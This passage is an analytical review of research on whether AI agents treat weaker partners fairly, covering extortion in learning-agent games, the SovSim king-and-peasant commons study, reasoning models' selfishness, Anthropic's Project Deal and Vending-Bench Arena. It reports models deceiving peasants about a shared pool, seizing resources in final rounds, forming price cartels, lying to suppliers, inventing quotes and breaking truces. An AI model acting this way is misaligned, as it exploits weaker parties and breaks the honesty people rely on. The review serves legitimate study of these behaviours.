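### Two extorters become cooperators

Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learned to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, and they learned to cooperate. An extorter rewards its partner for cooperating more, so when two extorters are both still learning, each pushes the other towards cooperation and neither keeps the larger share.

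The researchers then trained agents in mixed groups. In the neural-network experiments, three quarters of a learning-aware agent's partners were naive learners and the rest were learning-aware. The learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other, because they had learned to influence others by dealing with naive learners and had found from dealing with their equals that extortion doesn't work on everyone. When the researchers removed the naive learners, the remaining agents fell into mutual defection. They could no longer watch anyone learn, so they never found out that conditional cooperation changes a partner's behaviour.

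Agents from the mixed groups cooperated with other learning-aware agents but extorted naive learners. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had, so they worked it out from the partner's play. Tests among equals would have shown steady cooperation without revealing that the agents cooperated only with partners they could not extort.

Agents trained by an older method, M-FOS, defected among themselves. But when Meulemans and colleagues trained one of them against one of their own agents, with naive learners still included, the two ended up cooperating and earned almost the same, 0.853 and 0.850 a round, so the agent with the better training method did not get the larger share. However, both could follow a partner's learning over many games, so the gap in capability between them was narrow.

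### Too much foresight

A learning-aware agent can become the weaker party if its partner looks further ahead. LOLA, a well-known method from 2018, has an agent calculate how its own play will affect the partner's next few learning steps. Meulemans and colleagues decided not to train their agents against LOLA agents because the contest would be unfair. Their agents would watch a LOLA agent's whole course of learning many times over, while the LOLA agent could never observe theirs. They expected their agents to extort it just as they extort naive learners. The prediction is untested, but it follows from how the two methods work. On this view, an agent must be nearly as far-sighted as its partner to be protected from extortion, so no fixed level of sophistication is enough.

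In tests, two LOLA agents that looked a few steps ahead learned to cooperate. As the number of steps grew, their rewards fell because each tried to extort the other. A new naive learner trained against one of the agents that looked 20 steps ahead accepted unfair terms.

A LOLA agent looks ahead by modeling its partner, inaccurately, as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current strategy. Over a few steps, the modeled partner stays close to the real one, so the agent is in effect dealing with an equal. Over 20 steps, the modeled partner becomes an ordinary naive learner, and the agent learns to exploit that learner instead of responding to its real partner. Results improved when the researchers added an ordinary learning update based on the real partner.

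Gaining foresight therefore led the agents to stop cooperating, even though they had equal foresight throughout. Each had underestimated the other, and both did worse as a result.

### Learning during a game

Meulemans and colleagues had to decide in advance which agents would be naive and which learning-aware. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) did not make this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents played 100-round games with the same payoffs. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The researchers did not tell the agents which kind of partner they had.

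This training makes an agent learn at two speeds. During a game, it works out what its partner is like and adapts, using only its memory of the rounds so far. Language models can do something similar with the text they are given, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Between games, training slowly changes the agent's network. Other agents can extort an agent because it adapts during a game, and the slower learning between games lets it discover how to extort others.

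The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other in ten runs from different random starting points, under two quite different training methods. To find out why, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against the fixed strategies, until it could work out how a partner was playing and find the best reply during a single game. They then froze its network, so that it could still adapt within a game but not learn from one game to the next. A new agent trained only against this frozen one learned to extort it.

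The extorter earned about 0.9 a round under the first training method and about 1.25 under the second. Full cooperation would have earned each player 1. Weis and colleagues suggest that the second method either found a better way to exploit its frozen agent or had one that was easier to exploit. A frozen agent that cooperated in every round would have earned 0.5 against an extorter earning 1.25.

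In the last step, two extorters played each other while both kept learning. They moved towards cooperation, as in the earlier work. Under the second method, some pairs later went back to defecting, which Weis and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

The frozen agent differed from a live one only in being unable to learn across games, and that was enough for the other agent to exploit it instead of cooperating. Within a game, it could still identify a strategy it had never met and find the best reply in under 100 rounds. People may be in a similar position with an AI that learns from millions of conversations, if each person adapts only to their own.

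During training, an agent that recognised a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat defected against it most of the time. Suppose such a partner cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and with probability q after it defects. Steady cooperation earns the agent 2p − 1 a round and steady defection earns 2q, so cooperating earns more only if p exceeds q by more than one half. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, that happens one time in eight. This is a rough guide, because the fixed strategies also took their own last move into account. The best reply to most partners of this kind is therefore to take advantage of them, and agents that became reliable cooperators with one another had spent half their games learning to exploit such partners.

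### Mutual vulnerability

Weis and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. In one version, agents trained only against another learning agent, with no fixed strategies, so they had no reason to learn to identify what kind of partner they faced. In the other, agents trained with the usual mixture but were told at the start of each game either their fixed partner's full strategy or that their partner was another learner. Agents in both versions ended in mutual defection.

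More information did so much damage because an agent that already knows its partner's type doesn't need to find it out by watching, so it has less reason to learn to adapt during the game. If it doesn't adapt, its partner gains nothing by trying to steer it towards cooperation. Uncertainty made the agents respond to one another, which gave each of them a reason to cooperate.

Cooperation in these experiments seems to have depended on each agent being able to influence how the other learned, and on neither knowing at the outset whom it was facing. A large capability gap could remove both conditions. A much stronger agent might recognise a weak partner immediately, perhaps before they had interacted, and the weak partner might be unable to influence what the stronger one learned. This is an inference, because Weis and colleagues varied what the agents knew and whom they met, but not how capable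 they were.

The first half of the inference has more support than the second. In both studies, agents extorted their partners when only one side could shape the other's learning, and cooperated when both could. The evidence about knowing a partner's type comes from agents that had this information from the start of training and so never learned to cooperate. An agent that learned to cooperate before it could tell partners apart might keep cooperating once it could.

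Language models can also learn to exploit a partner's learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used the same small Gemma model that Tennant and colleagues trained on moral rewards. When two naive copies played the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting. The researchers then gave one copy a running count of past results and updated it only after its partner had been through five rounds of learning. This copy learned to steer its partner into results it could exploit, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in two other competitive games.

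The same method made both players better off in games where their interests were closer, such as the stag hunt, in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each settle for a hare alone. An agent that understands how others learn can thus lead them to a good result or a bad one. In such experiments, the result depends on what the game rewards.

### Scarcity and aggression

All the agents so far could benefit from a partner who cooperated. In an older experiment, agents could instead benefit from removing a rival. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering, where each apple earned a point. A player could fire a beam, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. The hits earned no points, but the shooter could meanwhile collect all the apples.

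The agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and were less aggressive where apples were plentiful. When further training changed how often they fired, they almost always fired more. The simulated world that ozb proposed, in which agents would rarely have to compete for food, resembles the settings with plentiful apples. An agent raised there would have had little practice in sparing a rival when removing it would help the agent.

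Leibo and colleagues compared this with a hunting game called Wolfpack, in which two wolves received a larger reward if both were near the prey when one of them caught it. The wolves hunted together more when the reward for joint captures was higher. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas when reduced to a table of payoffs for cooperative and uncooperative strategies, yet the same change to the experiment could encourage cooperation in one and discourage it in the other. Greater capability may therefore not push agents in the same direction in every setting.

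### Fairness rewards for unequal agents

These learning agents all maximise their own reward. Any that cooperate do so because it increases that reward, so the experiments test reciprocity and provide almost no evidence about regard for others. Some researchers instead change the reward so that an agent loses some of it when results are unfair. *Inequity aversion*, for example, subtracts one penalty when the agent is doing worse than others and another when it is doing better.

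In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found that fairness rewards can backfire among unequal agents. In one of their games, ten agents picked apples that grew back only if the pickers left some nearby, and each agent could use a beam to knock others out for 25 steps. Five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and the other five earned 0.5, so the low earners fell behind however well they behaved. Under inequity aversion, the penalty for falling behind was so heavy that the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under another fairness reward, which compares an agent's earnings with the average of the others, the low earners used the beam on the high earners because knocking them out narrowed the gap.

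Comparing raw rewards causes the problem. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence.

| What happens to the prisoner | Years with no earlier conviction | Years with an earlier conviction | Score on the prisoner's own scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects while the other cooperates | 0 | 5 | 1 |
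| Both cooperate | 1 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Both defect | 2 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Cooperates while the other defects | 3 | 8 | 0 |

If the prisoner with the conviction betrays the other, the betrayer serves five years and the victim three. Scoring each prisoner on their own scale shows who wronged whom, because the betrayer gets 1 and the victim 0. Comparing raw years makes the victim seem better off.

Demir and colleagues therefore scored each agent's results on its own scale before comparing them. They also weighted the fairness penalties by type of agent, aiming to hold those with more influence over the game to a higher standard. In a third change, agents learned how others were faring only from those they could see.

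Agents sustained cooperation much better under the revised rewards. In a game where taking a coin of the other agent's colour earns points but hurts the other agent, ordinary self-interested learners took every coin and averaged a return of zero. With the revised form of inequity aversion, high and low earners both learned to take only coins of their own colour. In the apple game, the low earners stopped targeting the high earners. When five of the ten agents had a wider beam, ordinary inequity aversion widened the gap between the two types of agent, and the revised version closed it.

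This is encouraging because the agents with the advantage cooperated even though they could have done more damage than the others. But their advantage was a form of structural power, and Demir and colleagues leave differences in learning ability to future work.

The method would also need to change before it could protect very weak agents. In the apple game, an agent lost 3 for each unit it was behind the others on average, and only 0.05 for each unit it was ahead. Most of the pressure therefore came from the penalty for being behind, which does not restrain an agent that is ahead of the others. The revised version makes both penalties heavier for an advantaged agent but keeps the ratio between them.

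Another problem with the personal scale is that it runs from the worst to the best result the agent has had so far. If a weak agent's best result is poor, that result still counts as a perfect score. A stronger agent could therefore keep others poor from the start and still appear to treat them fairly. Someone would have to judge what the weaker agents could have had, and if the capability gap is large, the stronger agent may be the only one able to do that.

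Agents may also disagree about what fairness requires. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives the larger total but splits it 4 and 1, while the other gives each player 2. LOLA agents, which can cooperate in a plain prisoner's dilemma, failed to cooperate in unequal games of this kind. Agents that could switch between standards of fairness did better, but Stastny and colleagues found that this flexibility also makes an agent easier to exploit. A weaker agent that accepts any reasonable standard may end up with whichever one suits its partner.

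### From equals to weaker partners

In the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues and by Weis and colleagues, agents met exploitable partners during training and got more reward by exploiting them, so we can infer little from the results about an agent that has never met anyone weaker. Neither group reports an experiment in which agents learn only among equals and then meet much weaker partners.

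The closest test of this question is a small experiment by Meulemans and colleagues. They started agents off with tit-for-tat, which treats every partner alike, and then trained them in a mixed group that included naive learners. The agents drifted away from strict tit-for-tat because other strategies were quicker at shaping the naive learners to the agents' advantage. They still cooperated fully with each other, so they kept treating equals fairly but stopped applying the same rule to everyone. However, the researchers had supplied tit-for-tat, so the agents had not learned it among equals, and training kept rewarding them for departing from it.

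Weis and colleagues could run a better test with agents they already have. They could take two former extorters that have learned to cooperate, stop both from learning further, and pair each with the non-learning partner from the earlier step. If the agents immediately went back to extortion, their cooperation had depended on the partner. If they kept cooperating, the researchers could let them learn again and count how many games it took for them to stop.

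A second version could add a share of the partner's payoff to the agent's own reward, as in the earlier game-theory model. With the payoffs in these experiments, the threshold for sparing a helpless partner is a share of one half. The researchers could train agents with different shares among equals, then pair them with naive learners and see whether those above the threshold still refrained from extortion.

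## Language models given power over others in simulated societies

Unlike the learning agents in the previous section, a language model has already learned from human writing about kings, fair shares and revenge, so it might spare weaker players even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. Researchers can test this by writing rules that give one copy of a model power over other copies and measuring how much it takes. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, from May 2026, does this with a simulation called SovSim.

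### Four players and a shared pool

Four agents draw on an imaginary pool of money that starts at $120. In each round, each agent may take up to $30, in steps of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. The game lasts at most 12 rounds. The agents can take a total of $60 a round ($15 each) from a full pool without shrinking it.

An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of the total that all four agents left. If an agent takes one more dollar, it gains about 33 cents and loses 25, for a net gain of about 8 cents, while each of the other three agents loses 25 cents.

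The game has four versions. In the first, four equal agents all choose at once. In the second, three workers choose first, and a boss sees what they took before choosing under the same $30 limit. In the third, a king also chooses last but can take everything the three peasants left in the pool. In the fourth and harshest, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and can misstate it.

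All four agents in a game run on the same model, so a king has more structural power than the peasants but is no more capable.

The study tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached round 12 for seven of the models.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
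| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperation among equals was almost universal, but it was a poor predictor of what would happen under a king. Averaged over all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could misreport.

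With five runs, the difference between 40% and 20% is a single game. The models were also set to choose the most likely wording each time, so repeated runs can be nearly identical, as with Llama-3.3-70B, whose five games under a king all lasted exactly two rounds. When the study allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's pool survived under a king in four of five runs at the higher settings, while GPT-4o-mini's never survived at any setting. I would trust a drop from 100% to 0% and put little weight on anything smaller.

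Misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain most of the collapses. In a separate test of 50 questions, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time. Yet in one game, the GPT-4o-mini king compared the payoffs for that round alone and took $72 of the $78 the peasants had left, which ended the game. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain the collapses either, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost the same when the players had neutral names such as Agent A and Agent D.

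### Who empties the pool

The pool tended to collapse sooner for models whose leaders took a larger share of what remained. Across the eleven models, the correlation between the share taken and how long the pool lasted was −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Part of this correlation follows from the rules of the game, because a king who takes everything in round 1 ends the game then.

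The correlation also doesn't show what the weaker players did. On average, GPT-5 took 37.3% of what the workers left as boss and 37.5% of what the peasants left as king. But the pool lasted all 12 rounds under the boss and fewer than four on average under the king. The workers didn't take more than an equal share of the sustainable amount until round 12, whereas the peasants typically did so by round 2.

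In one game, all three o3 peasants argued that the king would take whatever they left, so each should take the maximum of $30 immediately. They were right if the king was greedy, but if it would have held back, they destroyed an arrangement that could have lasted. A stronger agent that intends to treat others well therefore also needs a way to convince them that it will, but players in SovSim cannot talk, make promises or form alliances.

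Survival is also a poor measure of how well a leader treats the others. The GPT-5 boss took about $30 every round while its workers took about $9 each, and the pool stayed full. At those amounts, the boss earns $25.75 a round and each worker earns $18.75. If all four took $15, each would earn $20. This looks like a mild form of the extortion described in the section on game theory.

### Restraint that lasts until the final round

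Not all the kings that kept their pools alive did so out of kindness. In the surviving games that *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* displays for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last round. GPT-4o's king took roughly $15 to $20 a round until round 11, then about $75 in round 12.

The king's written reasoning changed along with its conduct. In round 11 it wrote that taking moderate amounts had kept the pool healthy and its long-term payoff high. In round 12 it wrote that this was the final month, so there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". All of GPT-4o's round-12 explanations, from both kings and peasants, mentioned that the pool would not need to grow back.

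A purely selfish king that can plan ahead would do much the same. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. The king can take $24 and still leave the $60 that will refill the pool, which earns it 24/3 + 60/4 = $23. Taking all $84 earns it $28 now and nothing later. Even if only one round remains after this one, the king does better by waiting, because it earns $23 now and $28 next round, or $51 in total. Taking everything is more profitable only in the final round, so we can't tell from the first 11 rounds whether a king cares about its peasants.

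Round 12 can, at least in principle, because the peasants have already moved and there is no later round in which they could take more in return. Their power to retaliate, k in the earlier model, is therefore zero. Taking $75 raised the king's payoff by $6.25 and lowered the peasants' combined payoffs by $56.25, nine times as much. A king that gave their payoffs more than a ninth of the weight it gave its own would have taken nothing. GPT-4o's king did not meet this threshold, which is far lower than the two thirds needed in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

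What we can conclude from this depends on how the model understood the game. Nobody loses real money, and a model may treat the game as a puzzle with a right answer. The instructions give every agent a formula headed "Your Payoff This Month" but no formula for anyone else's welfare. GPT-4o's king set out to maximise its payoff without being told to, but a prompt that mentions only an agent's own earnings encourages it to treat them as the score. A fairer test would also show the king, before it chooses, what each peasant will receive.

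Players in games without a king probably also overused the pool in the last round. When four equals share the pool sustainably, they earn $80 a round between them, or $880 over 11 rounds. If all four then take $30 in the last round, they empty the pool and earn another $40. Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash each earned exactly $920 among equals in every run, and their agents exceeded an equal share in one round out of 12. This reconstruction is an inference, and one of the study's other tables lists no overuse among equals. If it is right, these models' cooperation already depended on there being future rounds, and becoming king only raised the amount they could take in the last round.

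A much more capable AI would reach the final round whenever it stopped needing the others, and nobody would tell the humans when that happened.

### Kings who can misreport the pool

Letting the king announce the size of the pool also creates an incentive to lie about it. Across six models, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B never announced the true amount. Most kings understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less and leaves more for the king.

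These numbers are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they seem, because the instructions told the king that its announcement did not have to match the truth and asked it to explain its "strategy" for the announcement. The peasants also knew that the figure might be false. Misreporting the pool under these rules is closer to bluffing in poker than to lying, and a model that does it may still be honest where people rely on its word.

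The false reports also had less effect on the pool than one would expect from the survival rates. Across those six models, the average game lasted 4.53 rounds under an ordinary king and 3.83 under one who could misreport, a difference that could easily be chance. The king's average share of what the peasants left changed more clearly, rising from about 56% to 65%.

The kings' written reasoning also changed. Two people labelled samples of the models' reasoning as either prosocial (concerned with the group) or individualistic. The prosocial share fell from 90% to 50% for GPT-4o's king once misreporting became possible. For GPT-5, it fell from 80% as a boss to 25% as a king, and to zero as a king who could misreport. Each figure rests on only about ten samples, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. But the declines fit Carlsmith's example of the embezzling office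 worker, whose honesty matters more as opportunities to embezzle multiply.

One o3 king told the peasants that the pool held $80 when it held $120. It then took nothing, because it calculated that letting the pool refill would earn it more over the remaining 11 rounds. The peasants were not harmed that round, but the king had deceived them for its own long-term benefit.

### What people did with the same power

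SovSim copies a laboratory experiment from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), in which 280 students played a single round for money in anonymous groups of four. In the shared-pool game, a boss with the same limit as everyone else made no significant difference to how much the group left in the pool, but groups with a king left much less. The three peasants under a king also left less than equals did, and groups with a king came closest to destroying the whole surplus.

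With language models as well, moving last was much less dangerous to the pool when there was a limit on taking. Across six models, the pool lasted 8.23 rounds on average under a boss, who had a limit, and 4.53 under a king, who had none.

The appendix of *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also compares the amounts taken. It gives $18.16 as the average taken by human kings and concludes that GPT-4o's kings, who took $17.40 in the first round, behaved almost exactly like people. That comparison rests on a misreading, because human kings could not have taken $18.16 from a pool in which the peasants had left only $13.41.

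Cox and colleagues reported each choice relative to the $30 that an ordinary player could take. Each peasant left $13.41 of their own $30, so the three peasants left about $70 in the pool. The average human king took $18.16 more than $30, or about $48, which was roughly two thirds of what they could have taken.

By that standard, four of the six models compared were more restrained than people in the first round. Their kings took $12.60 (o3), $17.40 (GPT-4o), $25.80 (GPT-5) and $28.80 (o4-mini), while Llama-3.3-70B's took $60 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. But the students played only once, whereas the models had 11 more rounds to play, which gave them a reason to hold back. A model's last round is a closer comparison, and in that round GPT-4o's king took about $75. The students seem to have left more behind than GPT-4o did, though the comparison is rough because the students had no shared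 history and were playing for real money.

In *Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2022) later had people play repeatedly. Unequal power still reduced cooperation, so the prospect of future rounds did not remove the problem for people either.

SovSim leaves out the half of the 2011 experiment that may be the most useful here. In that half, the players started with $10 each instead of a shared pool, and every dollar they put into a common fund became $3. A group could earn exactly the same amounts in both games, and a king could seize the fund just as a king could seize the pool.

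Peasants behaved about the same in both games, but kings did not. On the same scale as the $18.16, the average king took only $0.63 from the fund. A king who was selfish, or who cared only about the final division of the money, would treat the two games alike. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to emotional reciprocity. Giving up your own money is more generous than leaving a common pool alone, so a king feels more obliged to people who give.

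Having language models play both games would help distinguish between the dispositions set out in the first section. A king that only calculates its payoff should take equally from the pool and the fund, while one that learned from human writing not to rob people of their gifts should spare the fund. Sparing the fund would still leave some doubt about how the king would treat weak partners, since a norm of repaying generosity doesn't protect someone who has nothing to give.

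### Does more reasoning make models less cooperative?

A stronger agent will presumably think longer and better than a weaker one. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its title comes from research suggesting that people who decide quickly are more generous than people who reflect.

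In the public goods game, a common project doubles the points that four players contribute and divides the total equally, so a player gets back only half of each point it contributes. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. Each pair of models played each game 100 times, and the table gives the result without reasoning, then the result with reasoning.

| Models compared | Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good | Average share given as dictator |
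|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash / Flash-Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet without / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

Cooperation fell very sharply in OpenAI's and Google's models. DeepSeek's models cooperated little to begin with. Claude remained almost as cooperative as before, which shows that reasoning at length does not always lead to defection.

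The dictator game is the most relevant to this question because the recipient can neither refuse nor retaliate. A reasoning model that cared only about its own payoff would give nothing. DeepSeek-R1 gave more than a quarter of the money, even though it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The most likely explanation is that the model learned a human norm about sharing, which it applies to gifts but not to strategic contests. If so, how well such a model treats weaker agents will depend on whether it classifies the situation as a gift or a contest.

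Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps before choosing. Contributions to the public good fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and with 15 steps the model contributed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Some of the selfishness may therefore have come from how the model broke down the task, before it weighed the options.

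*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Piedrahita and colleagues, found a similar pattern in public goods games where players could pay to punish those who contributed nothing. Reasoning models more often opted out of punishing and more often contributed nothing themselves, which lowered both their own earnings and the group's. In Li and Shirado's experiments, GPT-4o paid in 98% of trials to punish a player who had wronged somebody else, and o1 did so in 59%, though results for other companies' models were mixed. Weak agents may depend on third parties who are willing to accept some loss to protect them.

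The SovSim results suggest that reasoning doesn't always make models greedy. The o3 king, a reasoning model, took less in the first round than any of the other five kings in the comparison with people. In one game it worked out that leaving exactly $60 would refill the pool, and took only the $9 above that. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also reviews earlier work which found that models mostly ruined shared resources because they failed to think about long-term consequences, and did better when researchers made them think about those consequences.

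The games differ in what the models are told about future rounds. Li and Shirado's main games lasted one round, and in their longer games they told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. In SovSim, every agent is told how many rounds are left. I think reasoning makes these models follow their incentives more closely, so that they show restraint mainly when it benefits them. Claude's results and the dictators' gifts are the main exceptions. If so, this is discouraging for weak partners, because a stronger agent has little incentive to treat them well. The same reasoning models might behave differently if their prompts described a person in need instead of a payoff. We would learn more about their values from a study that varied only this than from more games about points.

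Li and Shirado's longer games also show how uncooperative reasoning models affect other agents. Agents in groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points each over ten rounds, while those in groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions while making fewer of its own. GPT-4o then began to contribute less and o1 somewhat more. With two of each, cooperation settled below 50%. The GPT-4o agents could protect themselves by no longer contributing, but SovSim's peasants have no such defence once the king has the last move.

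## Stronger models dealing with weaker ones

The kings in SovSim had more power than their peasants but no more ability. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which every agent had the same rights but some ran on a much stronger model.

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Each employee was then represented by an agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, without asking the employees for approval.

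Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning people later swapped the goods their agents had traded in it. Nobody knew which market was real until they had answered a survey about all four.

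### Prices between unequal bargainers

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences matter because the median price was only $12. Across the four markets, the average person made nearly three sales and three purchases. At that rate, someone with a Haiku agent would have lost $14 to $15 on prices alone. Haiku agents also closed about two fewer deals than Opus agents.

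The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. Worse bargaining probably doesn't explain all of that $5.55 difference, because the two kinds of pair traded different items. In a like-for-like comparison, the estimated effect of having Haiku as the buyer was about $2.45. Anthropic acknowledges that even this may overstate the effect of worse bargaining if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

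Small differences in price can mean large differences in who benefits. In one case, a broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80, which leaves $50 of benefit to divide. The seller keeps $35 of it with Opus and only $8 with Haiku, though either way she does better than if she had kept the bike. Similarly, a partner facing Press and Dyson's extorter gains by cooperating, even though the extorter gains more.

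The Opus agents could have produced this gap without intending to. They were trying to get good prices for their owners, and nothing in the published design suggests that an agent knew which model it was facing. An agent that cared about everyone in the market could have produced the same prices by representing its owner well. The gap would have remained even if every agent had been honest, kept its agreements and coerced no one. To close it, a stronger agent would have had to give some weight to the other side's interests, and its own owner might then have received less.

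The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals by Opus averaged 4.05 while deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. An average near 4 can conceal opposite complaints, but satisfaction with the deals did not differ significantly. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, a split that chance could easily produce. Participants made these judgements with the results of all four markets in front of them. With so few people, though, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

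Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less. A person with a weaker agent may be unable to make up for it with better instructions, although Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that prompting did affect how well agents performed.

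There is little controlled research on unequal negotiators. Anthropic reports that its price results resemble the conclusions of Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) on how a model's size affects its negotiating ability. It also says that economists studying AI negotiators have mostly used imaginary goods. Project Deal used people's real belongings, but its participants were volunteers from one company, and its agents were all Claude models that faced little competitive pressure.

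Weaker agents are also more vulnerable to partners who lie. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a model had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. The reports overlapped, so the model could detect lies by checking for contradictions, but nobody warned it that any source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying rose, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%.

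An AI that misses more lies has a lower k in the earlier game-theory model. But the scouts in this experiment were scripts, so the results show how easily a weaker AI could be fooled, not whether a stronger one would try to fool it.

### Rivals in a simulated business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, gives models a more obvious temptation to cheat. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulation, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers (some of them dishonest) and pays daily fees. It starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance.

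In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, the prompt included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to online notes entitled *Andon Labs*. Nobody tells the agents to cheat. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs compared the incentive to cheat with the incentive to commit tax fraud, since anyone who gets away with it keeps more money.

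The table shows what happened as companies released new models during 2026.

| Model and month | Reported conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Drew all three rivals into a price cartel | Best single-player balance so far |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April | Lied to suppliers and denied refunds | Lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Fixed prices, but no deception found | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena |
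| Claude Fable 5, June | Started cartels and lied to a supplier | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena |
| GPT-5.5, June | Never agreed to collude | Finished ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Broke 2 truces | First in the Arena, about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Broke 11 truces and invented supplier quotes | Second in the Arena, about $7,000 |
| Kimi K3, July | Broke 1 truce | Third in the Arena, about $3,200 |

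The evidence behind these entries varies in quality. Andon Labs' own posts, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), cover the May and June tests. The February entry relies on a secondhand account, Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The April entry relies on Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which repeats a claim by Sam Altman, the head of the company that made GPT-5.5.

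The July entries come from press reports. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes the broken truces, and TechFeed reports the final balances. TechRepublic also reports about $11,182 as Opus 5's result against its rivals, but that was its average balance when it played alone.

The models' conduct did not worsen steadily as they became more capable. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models, but Fable 5, which Andon Labs reported on 12 days later, behaved worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the model underlying both as the most capable the company had trained. Fable 5 finished last in its Arena contest despite its greater ability and its misconduct.

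In the June contests, GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel and still beat both Claude models, so an agent can do well in this market without colluding. This is the best evidence for optimists, although GPT-5.5's successor behaved differently.

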